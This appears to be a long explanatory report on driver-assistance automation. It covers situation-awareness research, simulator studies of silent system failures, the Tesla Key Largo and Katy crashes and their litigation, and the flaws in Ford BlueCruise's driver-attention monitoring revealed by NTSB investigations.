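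*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, found that people recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. But awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, so more automation does not always mean less awareness. A university thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, tested 30 people at five levels of automation and varied how much of the time it was on. The level affected awareness much more than the amount of time did. If that holds for driving, short spells of manual control may do little to keep a driver aware during the automated stretches between them.

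### Does "loss of awareness" explain anything?

John Flach warned in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995) that the concept invites circular reasoning. An investigator infers from a crew's mistakes that they lost awareness, then uses that loss of awareness to explain the mistakes. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel added in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that such terms replace one broad label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into observable processes, and that this makes the explanations impossible to disprove.

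Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness is distinct from performance. A person can understand a situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck. Researchers can compare what the person believes with the actual situation, then use the result to predict performance and choose a remedy. For example, poor perception might call for an alert, and poor projection might call for a display of what is likely to happen next.

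The critics are right about many accident reports. For Flight 447, the hypothesis that the pilot feared flying too fast is more useful than saying he "lost awareness", because that fear predicts which way he would move the stick.

Experiments strengthen the case made by Parasuraman and his colleagues. A freeze probe scores an operator's beliefs against recorded facts, regardless of what the operator does next, so awareness could have proved unrelated to recovery. Endsley and Kiris found that they were related. This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't prove that low awareness caused the slow recovery, since automation might have caused both. Passive processing is a more useful explanation than low awareness because designers can test it by giving operators decisions to make.

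### Showing drivers what the car has missed

A car can't warn its driver about a hazard it hasn't detected, but it can show what it has detected. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on silent failures with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a moving simulator in Guangzhou. All owned a car with driver assistance or knew how such systems worked.

The experiment tested two kinds of graphics overlaid on the view of the road: coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, and a green line showing the path it planned for the next three to five seconds. Twelve drivers saw the boxes, 12 saw the line, 12 saw both, and 12 saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half at night. Each driver met six silent failures, in which the car gave no alarm. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three,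 something hid it at first, as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. Drivers with graphics could see that the hazard had no box around it or that the green line ran straight through it.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. They had about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds less with hidden hazards than with visible ones. The boxes raised self-rated awareness by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale compared with no graphics. The green line raised trust by 16 points, from an overall average of 46, and the boxes and line together raised it by 21.

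Wang and colleagues then divided each display's estimated effect on successful takeovers into a part that worked through awareness and a part that did not. The units have no everyday meaning, but a higher number means that a takeover was more likely. Adding the two parts gives the last column:

| Display | Through awareness | By other routes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
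| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | about 0 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the three effects through awareness, all of which were statistically significant. But the green line's benefit through awareness disappears once its effects by other routes are added. None of the effects by other routes was significant, and with 12 drivers per display, the line may have helped or harmed overall. Still, a carmaker should want better evidence before installing a display that makes drivers trust the car more. The boxes look more promising, and they seem to have worked better alone than with the line.

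Flach's objection is a serious one here. The drivers rated their awareness with SART after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted. A driver who has just braked for a pedestrian will naturally feel that he understood the situation, so taking over may have raised the rating rather than resulted from greater awareness. A freeze probe shortly before each failure would have avoided this problem.

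A takeover counted as "successful" if the driver merely turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way in time. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so the results don't show how many of these drivers would have avoided the hazard. The paper also describes a "night-time vigilance effect" in which awareness rose after dark, but its tables show awareness 0.25 points lower at night.

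### Slower reactions and a stronger sense of control

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what drivers did during silent failures with how much control they felt they had. Its questions come from a later elaboration of the tracking and tracing conditions. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, mostly from Delft University of Technology, wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorized steering wheel. They had no pedals, and the car kept to 50 km/h. It repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road, and once in every automated trial it steered towards a motorcyclist.

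Each participant drove four trials in each of two modes. In shared control, the driver and the software both pushed on the wheel all the time. In traded control, the software steered until the driver applied a small force, then stopped steering completely. It began to take the steering back once the driver had eased off for a second.

Drivers reacted much faster in shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also used less force and stayed further from a collision. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. In shared control, they counted a reaction when the driver's force began to oppose the software's, so a driver who was only holding the wheel still might have been counted as reacting.

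After each trial, the drivers rated their experience from 1 to 10. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and the data confirmed one, which was that the more drivers and the software steered against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. The car was following a recorded path and had no understanding of the driver. A manufacturer could therefore make a car feel cooperative by adjusting the steering forces, without making it respond better to what the driver wants.

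Drivers who reacted more slowly also felt more in control, a statistically significant link in the opposite direction to the prediction. Complacency could explain this, if people who feel in control relax and react late. George and colleagues doubt it, because shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger sense of control. But their analysis found the link after accounting for the mode, so complacency could still operate within each mode. They suggest instead that late reactions require bigger corrections, which feel more like control. Under either explanation, a driver's sense of control is a poor guide to whether he has enough time left to act.

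Drivers also felt highly responsible in both modes, seemingly because the researchers had told them that the system might fail and that they had to intervene. People will apparently accept responsibility even for software that steers toward motorcyclists, so their acceptance doesn't show that they can fulfill that responsibility. Because the study had so few drivers, each driving for only about 14 minutes, George and colleagues present the results more as a trial of their method than as findings about drivers in general.

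### Where drivers look when the car is driving

In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 drivers in a real Peugeot 308 facing a wide screen. The simulated Level 3 car drove itself for a few minutes at a time and repeatedly prompted them to take over. A tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, and the drivers had no other task.

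The table shows how the share of looks at each area changed, with manual driving as 1:

| Area | Car driving | Driver taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Road and surroundings | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Tablet | 1.8 | 9 |
| Speedometer | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Central mirror | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Cai and colleagues found that with automation, drivers looked at the tablet more and the speedometer much less, but looked at the road about as often as before. This is a milder change than their claim that automation shifted attention from the surroundings to the technology. The takeover is more worrying, because the tablet then drew drivers' eyes away from the road just as they needed to understand the traffic.

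The drivers may have steadily watched the road because they had nothing else to do. Cai and colleagues cite an experiment on public roads by Linda Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), in which drivers did other tasks while the car drove. Those drivers looked at the road 41 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent when driving manually.

Cai and colleagues found weak evidence that drivers who trusted the system more looked at the tablet for longer during automation and took longer to check the mirror. The link is plausible, but each driver gave only one trust rating, at the end, and the study tested it against many eye measurements. Eight of the 78 estimates were significant, when chance alone would produce about four.

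### Why a texting driver may not be confused

In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, a conceptual paper with no experiment, Plum and Shi (2025) question whether researchers can infer mode confusion from behaviour at all. They imagine a driver using a Level 2 system who picks up his phone to answer a text. He may believe the car is in an automated mode that lets him look away, or he may know he has to watch the road and text anyway.

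Plum and Shi add that a driver who is confused about the mode can still behave correctly, by luck or because the car's design encourages it, and that a driver who understands the mode can misbehave because he is distracted or tolerates the risk.

Suppose that 10 of 100 drivers wrongly think they may look away from the road, and 6 of those 10 text. Of the 90 who know they must watch the road, 9 text. A researcher who treats texting as a sign of confusion will count 15 confused drivers. Only 6 of them are confused, and the count misses the 4 confused drivers who kept watching the road.

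A clearer display might help the confused drivers but would do nothing for the 9 who are texting deliberately. Plum and Shi know of no standard test for mode awareness in cars, and they recommend combining several measures. Researchers could pause a simulator at random times and ask drivers which mode is active and whether they may look away. The answers, combined with eye tracking, would separate most of the confused drivers from the careless ones.

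### From one session to months on the road

Almost all of this evidence comes from short simulator sessions. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues reviewed 103 papers on mode awareness in cars, aircraft and robots and found only one long-term study in everyday use, which followed Tesla driving for six months. That study appears to be Mica Endsley's record of driving a Model S, published in 2017, which would make it a study of one driver.

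The experiments probably make drivers look better at catching silent failures than they would be after months of use. Wang's drivers had practised on a silent failure and then met six more in one session, and George's met one in every automated trial after a warning. On the road, a driver may go for months without one and stop expecting it. Other differences could make drivers look worse in the experiments. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so people may take risks they would avoid in traffic, and real drivers can learn over time where their own car tends to fail.

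Comparisons between designs should apply to other settings better than the rates themselves. If boxes around detected objects worked better than a green line in Guangzhou, they may well do so elsewhere, but the share of events in which drivers took over, 85 percent, is a poor guide to ordinary driving. Even the comparison could change with use, because drivers who have just learned what the boxes mean notice when one is missing, but may not after thousands of uneventful miles.

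In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on volunteers who had driven for about a month, ten of them in Volvos with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. By the end of the month, those ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the 2026 experiments were far too short to detect such a change.

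## Tesla crashes in which the driver pressed the accelerator

Most drivers in the simulator experiments took over by braking or steering. A Tesla driver can also press the accelerator, which gives him control of the speed but can leave the software on and steering. In two fatal crashes, at Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 and at Katy, Texas, in 2026, the driver was pressing the accelerator. Both crashes led to disputes over how much the software contributed.

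### What each control switches off

Tesla has sold two main driver-assistance systems, both at Level 2. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's version of adaptive cruise control, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns and stops for lights and signs.

| Driver's input | Autopilot in a 2019 Model S | FSD (Supervised) |
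|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Switches off both functions | Switches it off |
| Turning the wheel | Switches off Autosteer, but cruise control stays on | Switches it off |
| Cruise lever or scroll button | Switches off both functions | Switches it off |
| Accelerator | Suspends cruise control, but Autosteer keeps steering | Raises the speed, but FSD can stay on |

When an Autopilot driver lifts his foot off the accelerator, cruise control resumes at the set speed. Degani got into trouble when his car did the same, but a Tesla driver can get into trouble while still pressing the accelerator, because the car may no longer brake for what is ahead.

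The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 manual, lists the brake, the scroll button and the steering wheel as ways to cancel FSD, but not the accelerator. It warns that pressing the accelerator may prevent the car from braking for obstacles, holding its lane in curves or obeying signs. The Mexican edition has the same list but omits the warning. Both editions suggest pressing the accelerator lightly to "assist" FSD if it hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light. Neither specifies how far the driver can press the pedal before it overrides FSD rather than assisting it.

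The Dutch and Mexican editions describe how the screen shows that FSD is engaged, but neither chapter describes a separate indication that the driver is overriding the speed. In the Dutch edition, a steering wheel icon turns from grey to blue. In the Mexican one, the words "Self-Driving" appear in blue beside a speed profile. The 2019 Model S did display a message on the dash, after six seconds of override, that cruise control would not brake.

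Tesla has also changed how drivers switch the systems on. On some older Model 3s, pushing the gear stalk down once started cruise control, and pushing it down twice also started Autosteer. Later cars use a scroll button on the steering wheel. Tesla's *Autopilot Features* describes a setting that determines whether one press starts both functions or only cruise control. In a newer version, drivers who have enabled FSD can't use cruise control by itself. That leaves fewer modes to confuse, but a driver who changes cars, or whose car has just updated its software, can press the same button and start a different function.

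### Key Largo, April 25, 2019

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the facts that both sides accepted about George McGee's crash. McGee was driving his 2019 Model S a few miles from home, on an unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction. He had engaged Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph. Autopilot stays engaged with the pedal 20 percent of the way down, and he never pressed it further, so the car kept steering.

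The driver dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it. The car detected a stop sign, the line on the road, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or brake. It crossed the junction and struck the Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

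The distances below assume a steady 62 mph, or 91 feet per second:

| Time before impact | Event | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 66 s | Dash message that cruise control will not brake | Over a mile |
| At least 11 s | Junction in clear view, had McGee looked | At least 1,000 ft |
| 1.65 s | Autopilot aborts, giving no cause | 150 ft |
| 0.55 s | McGee brakes | 50 ft |

At the trial, Tesla's lawyer argued that the alert 1.65 seconds before impact gave McGee enough time to avoid the crash or at least make it less severe, according to The Star's *Tesla spars in court over Autopilot alert two seconds before crash* (2025). The lawyer played the jury the sound of the alarm, although the court's order mentions only a visual alert. A driver looking up from the floor could hardly have stopped in time. Under hard braking on a dry road, a modern car needs roughly 115 to 135 feet to stop from 62 mph.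 McGee had 150 feet, so he would have had to start braking in less than half a second. With a normal reaction time of about a second, he would still have hit the Tahoe at around 45 mph.

The alert came 66 seconds before impact, which was plenty of time to react, but it warned the driver only that cruise control would not brake. The car's automatic emergency braking and collision warning could both work at up to 90 mph, but neither activated. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. Even if it had, that would not explain why the car gave no collision warning about an SUV it had detected.

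McGee testified that he knew the car would not stop for signs or traffic lights and that watching for them was his job, but he thought that on Autopilot it would stop for a parked car. He told the 911 operator, "I dropped my phone," and told the police he had been using cruise control. He had driven through the same junction safely almost 50 times in that car.

### Who was at fault

The victims' side said the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on the road where the crash happened. After an earlier fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed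 for, but Tesla did not reply.

The car's data also showed how McGee used Autopilot. In three months of ownership it had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch it on again. On his last trip he had already had one lockout and was one chime away from another. (Whether drivers can be kept attentive is a question that Ford's BlueCruise crashes raise more directly.)

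Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial. She dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and misrepresentation but let the claims about the design and warnings go to a jury. According to Stempel (2025), she reasoned that McGee's admission of careless driving did not put all the blame on him, especially since he had testified that he was counting on Autopilot to prevent a crash.

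In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's faculty blog. McGee was not a defendant. The jurors set the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share of that was about $43 million, and the jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total to the $243 million reported in headlines.

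Tesla said a pre-trial agreement capped punitive damages at three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total award to $172 million (Michigan Public, 2025). The plaintiffs replied that the cap was three times all the compensatory damages, or about $387 million, so the jury's award would stand in full.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told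 the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. In August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, still listed the appeal as pending.

### Katy, June 19, 2026

Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street in Katy with a speed limit of 30 mph, ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. At about 8:03 on a clear, dry evening, in daylight, a 2025 Model 3 went straight on, left the road and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver, who was alone in the car, had minor injuries.

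The driver told police that FSD was on. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way. Transport Topics (2026) reported this as the system not being engaged. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that the driver had engaged FSD and, before the crash, "manually overrode" it by pressing the pedal to 100 percent.

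The driver's statement and the NTSB's finding are compatible, because FSD can be on while the driver's foot determines the speed. The Dutch edition of Tesla's manual confuses the matter by using "overriding" to mean cancelling FSD in one place and pressing the accelerator while FSD remains active in another. Asking separately what controlled the speed and what controlled the steering would be more useful than asking whether FSD was on. The driver controlled the speed. The NTSB has not said what controlled the steering, and the Key Largo data don't help answer that, because McGee pressed the pedal no more than a fifth of the way.

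The NTSB also hasn't said why the driver pressed the pedal, how fast the car was going when he did, or whether the car gave any warning. Tesla says he kept the pedal down until the collision, according to Covering Katy News. He may have meant to speed up, or he may have meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal, as people also do in ordinary cars. In 1989 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. car safety regulator, attributed most of the sudden-acceleration cases it had studied to drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

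Why the driver pressed the accelerator matters for the criminal case. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1, which in Texas means recklessly causing a death. Pressing the wrong pedal by accident would not normally be reckless. The headline of Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) goes a little further than the evidence, because the pedal reading explains the speed but the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. NHTSA has also opened its own investigation.

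### When the car does not notice that it cannot see

In the Key Largo crash, the driver overrode a software function by pressing the accelerator, and the car displayed a message about it. NHTSA is investigating a different problem, in which fog, sun glare or dust blocks the software's view of the road and the car doesn't alert the driver.

FSD relies on cameras. According to the manual, if a camera becomes obscured, FSD may switch itself off, sound a chime and show an alert. But the software first has to detect that the camera's view is too poor. Mud over a lens should be fairly easy to detect. In glare or thin fog, the camera still delivers a picture, and the software may miss a pedestrian or a stopped car and keep driving without warning the driver.

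NHTSA opened the investigation in 2024 after crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million Teslas, according to Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. This is usually the last stage before the agency decides whether to seek a recall, and the investigation was still there in mid-July 2026.

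Tesla can fairly reply that a Level 2 driver has to watch the road anyway and can see thick fog for himself. That reply is weaker for glare, because a driver with a sun visor may see well while a camera facing the sun does not, and he can't compare the two views. The touchscreen shows the objects the car has detected, but according to the manual, it may leave out things that FSD takes into account. A driver who notices that a pedestrian is missing from the screen therefore can't tell whether FSD has missed her too. The coloured boxes that Wang and colleagues tested would help only if drivers could trust that a missing box meant a missed object.

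European regulators have since had to assess the same system under their own rules, but NHTSA's narrower question is whether the car can detect the limits of its sensors and warn the driver in time.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although he had little control over what it did. This protects the technology's reputation at the human's expense. One of her main examples was Air France 447, where much of the early public blame fell on the pilots. The term applies only if the person gets most of the blame and had little control.

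Tesla blames the driver, McGee, for the Key Largo crash. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) headed one section "McGee Was the Sole Cause of Plaintiffs' Injuries". *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* quotes the company's description of him driving through the junction with "his foot on the accelerator—overriding Tesla's safety features." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) likewise argues that a reckless driver overrode the car, that ordinary buyers would not expect a car to take control back from someone who is steering and accelerating, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

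Much of this is right. McGee had more control than Elish's idea allows for. Pressing the brake would have switched off Autopilot at once, and he had at least 11 seconds to see the junction. He knew that stopping there was his job. Of the four conditions of effective control, he had the means, the time and precedence over the software. He lacked the fourth, knowledge, mostly because he was looking at the floor.

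But the Chamber leaves the steering out of its argument. It says McGee steered with one hand while he searched with the other, although both sides had agreed before the trial that the car kept steering. In a car without Autosteer, a driver who bends down at 62 mph will soon drift out of his lane, so he has a strong reason to look up. Autosteer removed that reason while McGee's foot kept the speed up. McGee pressed the pedal himself, but Tesla decided that the car would keep steering for a driver who had suspended the braking, on a road where Tesla had instructed drivers in the manual not to use the system.

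The claim about other cars is also weaker than it sounds. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking, so two of the three missing safeguards already existed. It is less clear whether they would have prevented the crash. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that it "would not have happened" if Tesla had blocked Autopilot on such roads. Before the trial, however, he had accepted that McGee could have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at that junction. This uncertainty is the best argument for Tesla's appeal on liability. Still, assigning two-thirds of the fault to McGee, as the verdict did, is more accurate than calling him the "sole cause", as Tesla did, and it hardly makes him a "crumple zone" who takes the blame for the system's failures.

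The case for a crumple zone is weaker so far in the Katy crash. If the driver pressed the pedal on purpose, he had the control that mattered. A car could override a full press of the accelerator at the end of a residential street, which would probably have saved a life here. But the same override could trap a driver who needs to get out of the way of a truck. It would also take away drivers' precedence over the software, the same precedence that Boeing had to give back to pilots after MCAS.

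If the driver pressed the wrong pedal, he did not choose what happened, but the software is responsible only if it contributed. It could have done so, for instance, by failing to slow for the turn and startling him into stamping on what he thought was the brake. The car's data should show whether FSD was already slowing normally for the junction when he pressed the accelerator. If it was, a failure to slow can't have startled him.

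## Ford BlueCruise crashes and the monitoring of drivers' attention

In two fatal crashes eight days apart in 2024, the drivers of Ford Mustang Mach-Es touched neither pedal, unlike the drivers at Key Largo and Katy, who each had a foot on the accelerator. Both Ford drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways as long as they keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column checks whether they do. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes from the cars' recordings. In each, the monitoring software classified the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before the car hit a stationary vehicle.

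### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

At 9:48 p.m. a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane ahead of him. Investigators never learned why, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times Texas's legal limit. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda was visible from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman driving ahead of the Ford came upon the Honda suddenly but changed lanes in time. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, 5 to 15 seconds later by her estimate, killing the Honda's driver.

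The Ford driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again at 8 seconds. Neither alert escalated, so he must have looked up each time. In the last five seconds his gaze alternated between the screen (1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds), starting with the screen. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

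The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That is slightly too high, because the glance that set off the first alert began at least 34 seconds before the crash. The recordings show that he looked away for at least 10 seconds, which is still a third of that time.

### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

At 3:16 a.m. a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around both cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford ran into the Elantra at 72.4 mph. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

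The Ford driver had been in hands-free mode for 86 seconds. For the last five seconds, the software classified her as looking at the windshield. But a monitoring camera image from two seconds before impact shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text then, but they would not show whether she was using an app. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis.

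| Time before impact | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | First alert to look at the road | |
| 26 s | | Alert to look at the road |
| 8 s | Second alert | |
| Last 5 s | Eyes on the screen for 4 s and the road for 1 s | Gaze classified as on the windshield |
| 2 s | | Sensors track a moving car, probably the Genesis |
| 0.4 s | | Sensors detect the stopped Elantra, 49 feet ahead |
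| Last 0.2 s | | Software requests a collision warning |
| Impact | 74.7 mph, no braking or evasive steering | 72.4 mph, no braking or evasive steering |

The San Antonio car's BlueCruise module saved no data from the crash, so nobody knows what its sensors detected. The Philadelphia module saved only the last two seconds, too little to show when the Genesis swerved or whether it had been hiding the stopped cars. With an unobstructed view, the Ford driver could have seen them for about 5 seconds at her speed of 72 mph, or 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at 45 mph would probably have had time to at least start avoiding the Elantra. It is less clear what an attentive driver could have done at 72 mph.

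### Why the cars did not brake

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have previously tracked it moving. Ford told investigators that at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and that braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. This concern is reasonable, but the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cutoff. Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph the driver had to notice stopped cars that the cruise control would not slow for.

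Automatic emergency braking, a separate backup, was on in both cars. It acts only when the camera and radar together reach confidence level 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. In Philadelphia the level was still 0 when the Elantra was 26 feet away. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this kind to brake from highway speed at night for a stationary car.

A federal standard due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 will require automatic emergency braking to avoid a stopped car at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB estimates that braking from the same distance could have cut the impact speed in the San Antonio crash to about 39 mph. Until cars can do this, avoiding a stopped car depends mainly on the hands-free driver watching the road, and the camera-based monitoring system has to ensure that the driver does.

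### How BlueCruise checks where drivers look

The camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument display, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windshield counts as attentive. The warnings then escalate:

1. After five continuous seconds away from the windshield, the car shows a visual alert. It also sounds a chime, unless the driver is looking at the instrument display, where the visual alert appears.
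2. If a driver looking at the instruments ignores the visual alert, the chime follows three seconds later.
3. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a vibration.
4. As a last resort, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

Ford did not design the system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. An intoxicated driver who faces forward with open eyes satisfies it.

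### A glance that resets the timer

The five-second timer resets when the camera detects the driver looking at the windshield, even for 0.2 seconds. (After an alert for looking far from the road, such as at the floor, the driver has to look up for longer.) A driver who repeatedly looks at the screen for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds gets no alert, though he watches the road for 2.4 seconds per minute. At 75 mph, the car travels 528 feet during each look at the screen.

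A glance that short is unlikely to reveal an unexpected hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Anna Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) in which people watched brief clips of driving. Viewers missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard, and stopped cars on an empty motorway are rarer than that.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives cars safety ratings, has stricter criteria in its current protocol for driver engagement. A car must warn after 3 seconds of looking away, or once repeated glances add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. Applying both sets of rules to three repeated patterns gives:

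| Repeated pattern | Time spent looking away | BlueCruise in the crash cars | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 s away, 0.2 s on the road | 96% | No alert | Alert after 3 s |
| 2.8 s away, 0.2 s on the road | 93% | No alert | Alert after 10.6 s |
| 2.8 s away, 2 s on the road | 58% | No alert | No alert |

Even under the European criteria, a driver can look away more than half the time. But a driver can notice in two seconds that the car ahead is getting closer, and probably can't in 0.2 seconds.

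It is uncertain whether these criteria would have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford driver would have received each of his alerts at least two seconds sooner. By the second alert, his two long glances added up to at least 10 seconds within a 30-second period, which would have triggered the cumulative warning unless he had looked at the road for two full seconds in between. But he had already responded to two alerts by looking up and then going back to the screen. A third alert would have helped only if he had responded differently or the car had slowed down after repeated alerts.

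Stricter rules also have a drawback. BlueCruise counts the side windows as off-road, so checking for traffic before changing lanes uses up the same allowance for looking away as reading a map. Careful drivers who got too many alerts would learn to ignore them.

### A phone in the line of sight

The Philadelphia picture suggested a different weakness, and investigators tested it in November 2024 at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. They put a stand-in driver in a parked Mach-E and adjusted the steering column and his position until the live camera view matched the picture from the crash. He held a six-inch phone at the top of the steering wheel, and looked at it and at markers on and just below the windshield. The NTSB recorded how the software classified his gaze:

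| Where he looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windshield | Windshield |
| Windshield, both sides | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, left | Instruments | Alternated between the two | Instruments |

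The eye tracking worked well, with one ambiguous result in 15. But it measures only the direction of the driver's gaze, so it cannot distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held high enough to be in the same direction. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see what is between the wheel and the windshield.

The test involved one man, three inches taller than the woman who crashed. It shows that she could have used a phone without setting off an alert, and the picture makes it likely that she did. Alcohol could also explain why she did not react, and the NTSB did not try to separate its effect from that of phone use. Euro NCAP's criteria include detecting a phone held against the upper part of the wheel. A system could do this by recognising the phone or the position of the hands, instead of relying on gaze alone.

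### From steering torque to cameras

Despite these flaws, the camera is an improvement on the method many carmakers used before, which inferred attention from the small forces a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking, and some drivers have hung weights on the wheel to imitate one. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In March 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a concrete barrier's crash cushion at about 70 mph. Its driver, who died, had been playing a game on his phone.

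Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Uber was developing software to drive without a human, and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but its managers rarely checked the recordings, and recording an inattentive operator improves safety only if a person or software acts on the recording. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

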